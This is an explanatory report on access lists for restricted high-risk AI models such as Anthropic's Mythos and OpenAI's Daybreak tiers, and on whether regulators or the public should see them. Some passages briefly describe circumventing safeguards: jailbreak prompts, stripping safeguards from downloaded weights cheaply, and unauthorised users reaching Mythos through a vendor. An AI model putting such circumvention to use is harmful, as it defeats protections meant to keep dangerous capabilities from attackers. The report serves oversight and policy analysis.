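# Should regulators see who has access to hazardous-capability AI models?

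## What an access list records and who could see it

Some AI developers give their most capable models only to users they have chosen. An access list records which organisations and people may use a restricted model, on what terms and since when. On 2 June 2026 the US company Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software and that the company had called too dangerous for the general public. Roughly 50 organisations already had access. The new ones came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications, and Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Should only Anthropic know who they are, or should a public authority or everyone know too?

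Regulators in other fields have faced the same question for decades. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it can hold a select agent, a pathogen or toxin officially listed as a potentially severe threat to public, animal or plant health. A person or firm that makes, ships, prescribes, dispenses or studies controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Both registers exist largely to prevent diversion, the passing of a controlled item from lawful to unlawful hands.

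### What makes a model hazardous

A hazardous-capability model is an AI model that can give serious help with large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model can gain this ability without its developer intending it. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to break into software; according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Engineers can use the same skill to find and repair flaws that intruders would use to break in, so a developer who blocks such work for everyone also takes the tool away from defenders.

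Under a restricted-access programme, only approved users get a model, or a version of it with safeguards lifted. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse certain requests and the automatic filters that block requests or answers. Developers have gone furthest with these programmes in cyber security. In biology, *BioTIER* (2026) proposes wider access for verified researchers, though even they would face limits on select agents. It notes that nobody has systematically deployed user verification for this purpose.

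Developers and governments classify models separately but use confusingly similar terms. Anthropic calls a model "covered" when its abilities are substantially greater than those of earlier models and raise the risk from misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists both Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a "covered frontier model" is one that the US government judges to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. A "trusted partner" is an organisation chosen for early access to such a model.

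### Hosted access and downloadable models

An access list depends on the model being hosted, meaning that its weights, the numbers produced by training, stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests to those computers over the internet, and each request includes a login or an API key, a secret string of characters that a program sends to identify the account. The developer can therefore link every request to a customer, log it and decide which safeguards apply.

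Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how an organisation gives its users access. Anthropic issues a "grant" to the organisation, whose administrator attaches it to a workspace, a separate compartment of the account, and adds the approved users. Some grants cap the number of users. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a team that tests defences by attacking them may have up to 75 users, and a team that tests systems such as power grids may have up to 25. If an organisation exceeds its cap, every workspace with the grant loses access until the number drops.

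In Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber programme, reduced safeguards are off by default even after a customer is approved. An administrator enables them for particular users or projects, and the user then switches them on for a request. Daybreak Blue, the tier for defensive work, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Reducing refusals on Astra requires Daybreak Red, the tier for advanced security assessments. One customer can therefore hold several different permissions at once, and a list of customers' names alone would omit most of this information.

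The access list shows who may use a model, and a separate log shows what each account did with it. Anthropic retains requests and answers for its covered models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist who surveyed ways to govern AI models in use, found account identification and traceable logs at all four providers he examined: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari rates these measures as deployable now, but warns that they work against ordinary users of a cooperative provider and much less well against a provider that wants to deceive.

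An entry also doesn't prove who is using the account. OpenAI has an outside firm check applicants' government identity documents and protects accounts with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The identity check links a real person to the account, and the passkey makes it harder for someone else to log in. Neither shows what the person intends to do. *BioTIER* lists this difficulty along with the sharing of login details.

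None of this holds for downloadable models. The host of a model can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model (Toh and Jain 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. The new holder can also remove the safeguards, which cost under $200 of computing in one experiment on a Meta model. A developer could ask downloaders to register, but the record would end with the first recipient, who can pass the file on to anybody. No meaningful access list is possible for such models, so the question of who should see one arises only for hosted models.

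### What one entry could hold

Anthropic already collects most of what a full entry would need. A company applying on behalf of its in-house attack team supplies its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying may have to show a photo ID and take a live selfie. The company describes its work, names the team and its lead, and gives an approximate headcount. It must also provide evidence, such as a current security certificate together with testers' professional qualifications or a redacted internal test report. Checking identity, background and purpose before granting access is called vetting. Revocation means ending a user's access or registration for cause, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

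The entry below is an invention, for a fictional electricity company.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Penhallow Power Networks; address and company number |
| Named people | The applicant; a testing team of nine and its lead |
| Model version | Model M, version 2 |
| Safeguards lifted | Blocks on writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in); safeguards on biology stay on |
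| Stated purpose | Tests of the company's own control systems; no work for clients |
| Evidence checked | Company register, listing as a grid operator, security certificate, two testers' qualifications, one redacted test report |
| Dates | Application 2 March 2026; approval 16 March; next review 16 September |
| Refusals and removals | 20 February: refusal of a first application, evidence missing. 4 June: removal of one tester, who had left the company |

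The fields in an access list determine what anyone can later do with it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as five US senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff.

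### Who could see it

A list can be more or less visible, and the possibilities form a ladder:

1. Developer only. Nobody outside the company sees the list, though users may name themselves, as IBM did when it joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos.
2. Regulator on request. A regulator can demand the list, or single entries, when it has a reason to ask or after an incident.
3. Regulator by standing report. The developer sends the list and later changes to it at fixed intervals, without waiting for a request.
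4. Regulator with approval power. No user goes on the list until the regulator agrees.
5. Public totals. The developer or the regulator publishes how many users there are, of what kind, and how many it has refused or removed. This is aggregate disclosure.
6. Public names. Anyone can read who has access.

Under confidential disclosure, the regulator gets the list but may not publish it. Levels of disclosure can also be combined, so a regulator might receive every name while the public receives totals. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar split for records of an AI company's own decisions, such as whether to release a model. A supervisor would read the full record and the public a summary, with a stated reason and period for anything withheld. A public summary of an access list could use categories like those in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which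 proposes giving defenders better AI tools than attackers. It sorts users into "keystone defenders" such as makers of operating systems, other trusted actors such as smaller operators of critical systems, and everyone else.

Approval power fits awkwardly on this ladder because deciding who gets access is different from seeing who has it. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to check from the authority to stop, and the same distinction applies to access lists. A regulator that gets a standing report may see every name but be unable to remove any. A government may also choose the users without the public seeing the list. In June 2026 OpenAI opened its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Yet the administration's list of trusted partners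 was still not public in August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Sometimes it is unclear whether a government can approve users or only see who they are. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest cyber tier "in collaboration with the US government", a phrase that doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, inspect or restrict. A ministry that only asks informally is part of the government but not a regulator, and in principle a company can refuse. In practice, the difference can be unclear. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would now need government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not approve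 AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

### What a list could be for

An access list can help trace an incident. A handful of people in a private online forum reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anyone investigating how they got in would sensibly start with the people who had authorized access, then ask for their account logs. They would need to ask quickly, because the logs may be deleted years before the list entries.

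A list could also help to spot a refused applicant who tries another company. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days, and nothing stops them from applying to OpenAI in the meantime. Each developer's records cover only its own refusals, but a regulator with both lists could notice the same registration number on both, provided the lists include refused applicants.

An outside inspector could also check the developer's own vetting. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have certain protections in place, such as multi-factor authentication, and the inspector could pick entries and test whether the evidence supports the approval. The inspector would then be judging the company that keeps the list more than the users on it.

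The last purpose is to expose favouritism. Early access is valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A developer might favour its business partners, or a government might favour its friends. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), from the US advocacy group Protect Democracy, sought records on participants in the government's review of new models. The group said it was concerned that companies' financial ties, including donations to President Trump's political interests, could affect which of them received favourable treatment.

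### What people fear from disclosure

The first concern is that the list could leak. A stolen list would show who has access to a powerful tool, and perhaps which systems they are testing. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that makers of operating systems and security products are already high-value targets for foreign states. Each additional copy of the list gives thieves another place to steal it from.

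Companies also worry about trade secrets. A customer list has commercial value, and a stated purpose may reveal a firm's plans or weak points. The five senators asked the administration how it would protect confidential business information when it restricts a model. Business customers have already objected to Anthropic keeping their requests, which made it hard to use the models with sensitive material (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). That dispute was about logs, which contain far more than an access list does.

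Privacy matters most for individuals. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can apply to Anthropic in their own names, with a passport or driving licence. A public list could expose them to harassment or approaches from criminals. The privacy risk grows if a regulator that holds the list can also access the logs behind it.

Finally, officials could use their oversight for political gatekeeping. An official who can see who has a model may press the developer to drop a user, and one with approval power can refuse a user. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, called the administration's arrangements a "de facto licensing regime". In June 2026, OpenAI accepted government approval of its customers as a temporary step, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

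## Project Glasswing: a list kept by Anthropic

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a programme in which member organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic chose the members and has publicly named very few of them.

### What the model could do

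In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

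Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But an outside test also found the model unusually capable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best, and at that time no other model had reached the end, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

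### Which members the public knows

At launch Anthropic named eleven partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. The public could therefore identify about one member in five at launch, and about one in twenty after the June expansion.

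A few more names became public in other ways. Mozilla announced in April that it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among the June additions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). So what the public knows depends on which members want publicity and which ones interest journalists. A regional water company with access would probably be in neither group.

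Anthropic has been more open about results. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June. This is good evidence that the programme helped defenders, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the right organisations were in it.

### How Anthropic chose

Anthropic first described the unnamed members only as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure. In June it gave a fuller test, which was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic did not publish its estimates for individual partners or say how many organisations had asked to join and failed.

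This makes favouritism hard to rule out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were founding partners and also sold access to the model through their cloud services. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the kinds of operating systems and browsers in which Mythos had found flaws, so they would have qualified under almost any sensible standard. Less obvious candidates are harder to judge. A hospital software firm that got in might look much like one that did not, and an outsider cannot compare the two without knowing who they are.

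Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in the industry, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic seems to have anticipated some of this, as its launch announcement suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might be the ideal home for such large security projects in the medium term. Anthropic still ran the programme itself in November.

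### What US officials knew

Anthropic wrote on launch day that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Who Decides Which Organizations Get Access to Frontier Cybersecurity AI?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed on 14 April that the company had briefed the Trump administration. Neither account mentions the list of members.

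By the end of the month, officials knew at least how many organisations Anthropic wanted to add. The company planned to admit roughly 70 more, raising the total from about 50 to about 120, and the White House told it that it disagreed. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and an administration official confirmed it anonymously to Bloomberg, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work.

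The second objection was awkward for the government because the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence for the United States, was itself using Mythos. Officials were therefore objecting to new users partly on behalf of an existing one. A regulator that depends on the same limited service as the companies it judges has a conflict of interest, even if its security concerns are genuine.

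Anthropic disputed the premise. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint" and adding that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more parties. About a month later, Anthropic admitted roughly 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had objected to. It said it had worked closely with the government, its existing partners and others for several weeks. Neither side has publicly explained what changed, or said whether officials agreed to the additions or saw the names first.

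None of these reports mentions a legal order. The White House was trying to use something like the approval power on the ladder above, without being a regulator. The public learned of it only because people talked to reporters.

### Europe's long wait

Britain's institute tested Mythos Preview early, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, struggled to get access for any EU body. According to The Next Web, the Commission and Anthropic held four or five meetings, starting shortly after the launch, before progress stalled and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case. According to *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, from the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA to discuss the model's risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering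 the Commission access to one of its own models.

One difficulty for the negotiators was settling how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems once European bodies began using the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cited the Financial Times. Because Anthropic keeps users' requests and answers, a public agency that uses Mythos may reveal sensitive details of its networks to a foreign company.

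The Commission had little legal leverage in the spring. The EU's AI Act lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to make a high-risk general model available for evaluation, but that power began only on 2 August 2026. CMS also thought it was unclear whether the Act covered a model that Anthropic was not offering in the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that once the powers took effect, the Commission would secure access if it needed it.

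On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing, and an agreement seemed close. Within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU lost that access because of the US order barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5. Some existing Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that members were at first confused about which models they could still use, and that Anthropic did not clarify.

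ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive purposes only. The Commission credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, and neither side has said whether the new fines played any part. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA had not received. The article cited an unnamed insider who said the British institute had not received it either. It was unclear which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

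CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American laboratory for a place in the programme. The complaint is fair, but it concerns access to the model, and an authority can test Mythos thoroughly without knowing who else is using it. None of the accounts of the EU talks mentions a request for the other members' names, even though an attack by one of them could have hit European systems.

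### Users who were not on the list

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on launch day and had used it regularly since. It based this on documentation and an account from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems.

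An access list would not have revealed these people, even if a regulator had held a perfect copy from the first day. They were not customers, and they reportedly got in through a supplier to Anthropic, whose staff would not appear on a list of approved customers. To cover everyone who can reach a model, the list would need to include the developer's own employees and contractors.

The same gap exists among the approved members. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the partner firms probably had access, and said a leak "was bound to happen". He had no count to go on, but the estimate is plausible for companies as large as Microsoft and Apple. He also argued that China must already have broken in, but his only evidence was how easily this group had done it.

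Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident had spread beyond the vendor's system, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, which cites the Australian Financial Review. In April the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had tried the model's offensive abilities, according to the technology site VKTR. It has published no findings since. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg's report, two weeks after the launch. A regulator with a right to incident reports could have asked about all of this, and might have learned more from the answers than from the list of members.

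### Who can use Mythos now

The current version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. It uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but Fable has strong safeguards on cyber security and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos through two programmes, one for cyber security and one for the life sciences.

The cyber programme has become much broader than Glasswing was. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, and Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in all of them:

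| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

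An independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply for a model that in April was open only to about 50 organisations. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards to the tier, so the researcher does not get everything a top-tier team gets. Existing Glasswing members are moving into Specialized Access, the top tier, and need no new approval for current models.

In October Anthropic also published the factors that can lead it to turn an organisation down. It considers the nature of the work, whether it can verify who the organisation is, and the legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria are more informative than anything it published for Glasswing, but they leave Anthropic wide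 discretion, and it has not said how much weight each one carries.

Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, the organisation's administrator can add people without a new application. Defense Access has no default limit on their number, and on the subscription plan for small teams it covers everyone in the account. In the two higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application may join, and the organisation must attest that it carries out background checks. If a company's in-house attack team relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply for itself. That rule would put some contractors on the list who might otherwise have worked under a client's name without being identified, though it does not apply to Anthropic's own vendors.

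Others use Mythos indirectly. In August Anthropic let its large business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests patches, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It was also working with security companies to build the model into their products. In one approved arrangement, a security firm's staff run the model and give clients only finished reports or repaired code. Those clients pose less risk than people who can prompt Mythos directly, so a list could reasonably leave them out. A regulator would still need to know which firms sell such services, because each handles many clients' code and systems.

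### Whether any authority receives the list

Anthropic's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the users as vetted organisations and gives no number. The company has not published the number of users in each tier, applicants refused or users removed. Nothing it has published suggests that it sends the full list to an authority in the United States, Britain or the EU.

The US government presumably sees some of the names in Specialized Access, since it takes part in the reviews. Anthropic has not disclosed which agency is involved, what part of an application the agency reads, or whether it keeps a copy. Anthropic says it is working with the government to widen the range of eligible organisations at home and abroad, which suggests that officials influence eligibility as well as admission. Anthropic mentions no government role in reviewing applications for Defense Access and Red Team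 Access, so on the published evidence it alone holds the list of those users.

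## Trusted Access for Cyber: OpenAI's list of verified people

OpenAI's list is much longer than Glasswing's and includes private individuals. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams on 14 April, a week after Anthropic launched Glasswing. The company wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted access to depend on clear criteria and identity checks, automated as far as possible.

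Outsiders wondered whether Anthropic had picked the right organisations for Glasswing. OpenAI aims to admit any legitimate defender, so the main question about its list is whether its checks on applicants work.

### Getting onto the list

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, and OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region. The applicant first turns on a login mode that disables passwords and codes sent by email or text, and registers a physical security key. An outside firm, Persona, then checks the applicant's identity from a photograph of a government document, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described. Most people finish this step in a few minutes, according to an OpenAI document quoted in *Cyber authentication failure*, a thread on the company's user forum. The user who started the thread had passed Persona's check, but OpenAI's page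 had not registered the result.

OpenAI then decides whether to approve the person based on their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That ability is hard to measure, so the company keeps some of the discretion it said in April it wanted to avoid. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or describe the checks behind it, so people who fail may never find out why.

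Organisations apply separately from individuals, describing their security work and saying which OpenAI account they will use. OpenAI may vet an organisation without checking each employee's identity. It therefore has the firmest proof of identity for individual applicants, who can apply only for the weaker of its two tiers.

### What approval unlocks

In April the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could analyse finished software without its source code. In August OpenAI introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red:

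| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Ordinary users | Nothing; general models keep their standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, and a few individuals as exceptions | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
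| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Organisations that OpenAI clears for this model | GPT-6 Cyber |

The Blue and Red tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test in which the company sent its models advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. The test measured how often a model responded, not whether the attack would have worked.

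Blue users still get a powerful tool. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised model when OpenAI tested how well its models found and reported flaws. Even so, the Red part of the list would be much more useful to a regulator who could see only one part. It would also raise fewer privacy problems, since nearly all of its entries should be organisations.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the tightest controls. OpenAI trained it to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Customers who connect their own programs to it must send requests from internet addresses OpenAI has approved. An access list for this model could therefore record where requests may come from as well as who may send them.

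### Astra: a "Critical" model that the public can use

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets safeguards according to risk. The rating means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction. OpenAI still released Astra broadly on 3 September and restricted only the version with reduced safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

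At first, a small group of testers had that version. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that they included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. That access was still not available in late November, and the same limit applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version with the same rating.

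Anyone can use the ordinary version, so OpenAI relies on its safeguards to stop people who are not on the list from getting forbidden cyber help. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring back up these refusals, but an attacker who got past all of this from an ordinary account would not appear on any list of approved users.

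OpenAI also tracks accounts it considers higher risk. Astra refuses them a wider range of requests, and monitoring systems analyze more of their activity together. An investigator looking for misuse might learn more from these accounts than from the approved ones.

### Monitoring and removal

Some customers have zero data retention, which stops OpenAI from keeping their requests and answers in the usual way. In April OpenAI warned that these customers might face limits on the more permissive models. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and customers that have it must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also warned that it may know less about who is using a model and why when a request comes through another company's platform. Approved customers can now use some Daybreak models through Amazon's cloud service, so investigators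 might need Amazon's records too.

Users agree to test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not share or resell access. An individual can also lose approval for routine reasons, such as turning off the required login mode or no longer having a registered security key. They may reapply, but they have to repeat the identity check, and OpenAI does not promise to readmit them. Losing access to Daybreak Blue is milder than losing access to Mythos, because the person keeps their ChatGPT account and can still use Astra with its standard safeguards.

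OpenAI has found a technical fault in its verification process at least once. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked some users to apply again. OpenAI apologised for the disruption, but did not say how many accounts lost access or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the checks. A regulator that received reports of such errors could ask OpenAI for this information.

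### Published numbers and the Daybreak partners

By September thousands of people across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A workspace is a shared account, and one organisation may have several. OpenAI did not break the total down by tier or country, or publish the number of refusals and removals alongside it, so the figures give little indication of how selective the programme is.

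The users include defence and law enforcement organisations. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve such customers, so it might reject a police contractor that OpenAI accepts. The list will probably also gain many small organisations, because OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, power grids, local governments and community banks. Many of these organisations have few security staff to supervise how colleagues use the models.

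Daybreak is OpenAI's range of cyber security products. It includes Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak Access, through which OpenAI decides who gets reduced safeguards. Daybreak also has a partner scheme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, Cloudflare and three companies that were also named members of Glasswing (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). By September OpenAI was calling its partners the Daybreak Defense Network, which offered more than 35 products and services.

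OpenAI describes the partners as suppliers and gives them no role in running the access programme. They get Blue or Red access through the same system. As with the security firms that use Mythos for clients, only the partner can prompt the models, and only the partner would be on the access list.

### What governments can learn

OpenAI's April and August announcements and its current overview of the programme do not mention giving users' names to any government or promise to withhold them. The US government knew who some of OpenAI's customers were in June, when it approved the first users of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that arrangement covered only that model's launch. Governments also use the programme, and in August OpenAI had a separate application form for them.

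Anthropic also uses Persona for identity checks and has been more explicit about them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user's verification data stays with the user, Persona and Anthropic unless a valid legal process requires disclosure. Anthropic's *Identity verification* adds that Persona holds the identity document and selfie, which Anthropic can view when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. These terms allow Anthropic to answer a lawful demand but seem to rule out sending identity data to a regulator voluntarily, so a standing report that included this data would probably have to be required by law.

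Persona processes documents for both companies' applicants. A breach there could expose people on both lists, even if neither developer lost anything.

### Vetted access in biology

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a study of how academic researchers get access to advanced AI, reports that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program approves eligible organisations for 365 days, or about 182 in high-risk cases. A fixed term gives the company a regular occasion to check whether users still qualify. OpenAI's overview of Trusted Access for Cyber mentions no expiry date.

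The research group SecureBio has suggested a general scheme for such access. *BioTIER*, its set of 542 test questions, divides sensitive biology into two bands. Models would refuse questions in the narrower, more dangerous band, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, from nearly everyone except researchers testing the safeguards. Verified scientists supervised by their institutions could ask about the wider band, which includes general methods of engineering viruses.

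Besides shared logins and hidden intentions, SecureBio warns of impostors who might fool the identity check. Physical security keys would make a stolen login harder to use remotely, but people in the same laboratory could still share a key. Institutions also differ in their rules and in how well they can monitor their staff. These differences in monitoring seem the most serious problem, because the proposal relies on institutions to notice what a developer cannot see. Two places listed as "university laboratory" might supervise their staff very differently.

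Vetting also does less good if another model will answer the same questions. SecureBio tested 52 models on 398 questions that they should not answer for general users, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, gave a substantive answer to 379. SecureBio did not check whether the answers were accurate or useful, so the test doesn't show that DeepSeek could help someone make a weapon. But someone turned away by one developer can easily find a model that will try to help. Restricting access to a biology model therefore matters most when that model is clearly better than the ones people can download.

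### How well academic programmes define access

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, studied what happens after a researcher gets access to AI. She collected 15 publicly documented access pathways on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. Each had to offer advanced models or computing power suited to AI, name academic or non-profit researchers as users, publish its terms, and be taking applications or planning to. AI developers ran six of the ten, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three.

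She then had the terms coded against a fixed list of ten features in two AI-assisted passes, each done without access to the other's results. Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Between five and seven, depending on the pass, did not say who was responsible for how the access was used or for people added to an account. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for universities to meet, but both passes found only three.

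She also followed her own request. A university's policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether her research group could use a workspace with 25 places, and 18 days later she had received only an automated ticket. One case can't show how common such delays are, but it shows that an institution can have a detailed policy without a working way to reach a decision. If biology programmes rely on institutional oversight, a developer would need to check that it works in practice.

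The study has other limits. It covers mostly American programmes at one point in time, and published terms may differ from actual practice. The two passes often disagreed on questions of interpretation. On whether a researcher could go straight from an award to using it, their agreement score was 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Lavinda also has access through one of the programmes she studied.

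Most of the awards were ordinary research support, such as free accounts, credits or computing time, so the study provides little evidence about access to hazardous capabilities. Anthropic's life sciences programme was the closest match among the ten, and its terms were clearer than most. They stated how long approval lasted, and both passes found that they shared responsibility between the parties.

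## The US government's approved lists of 2026

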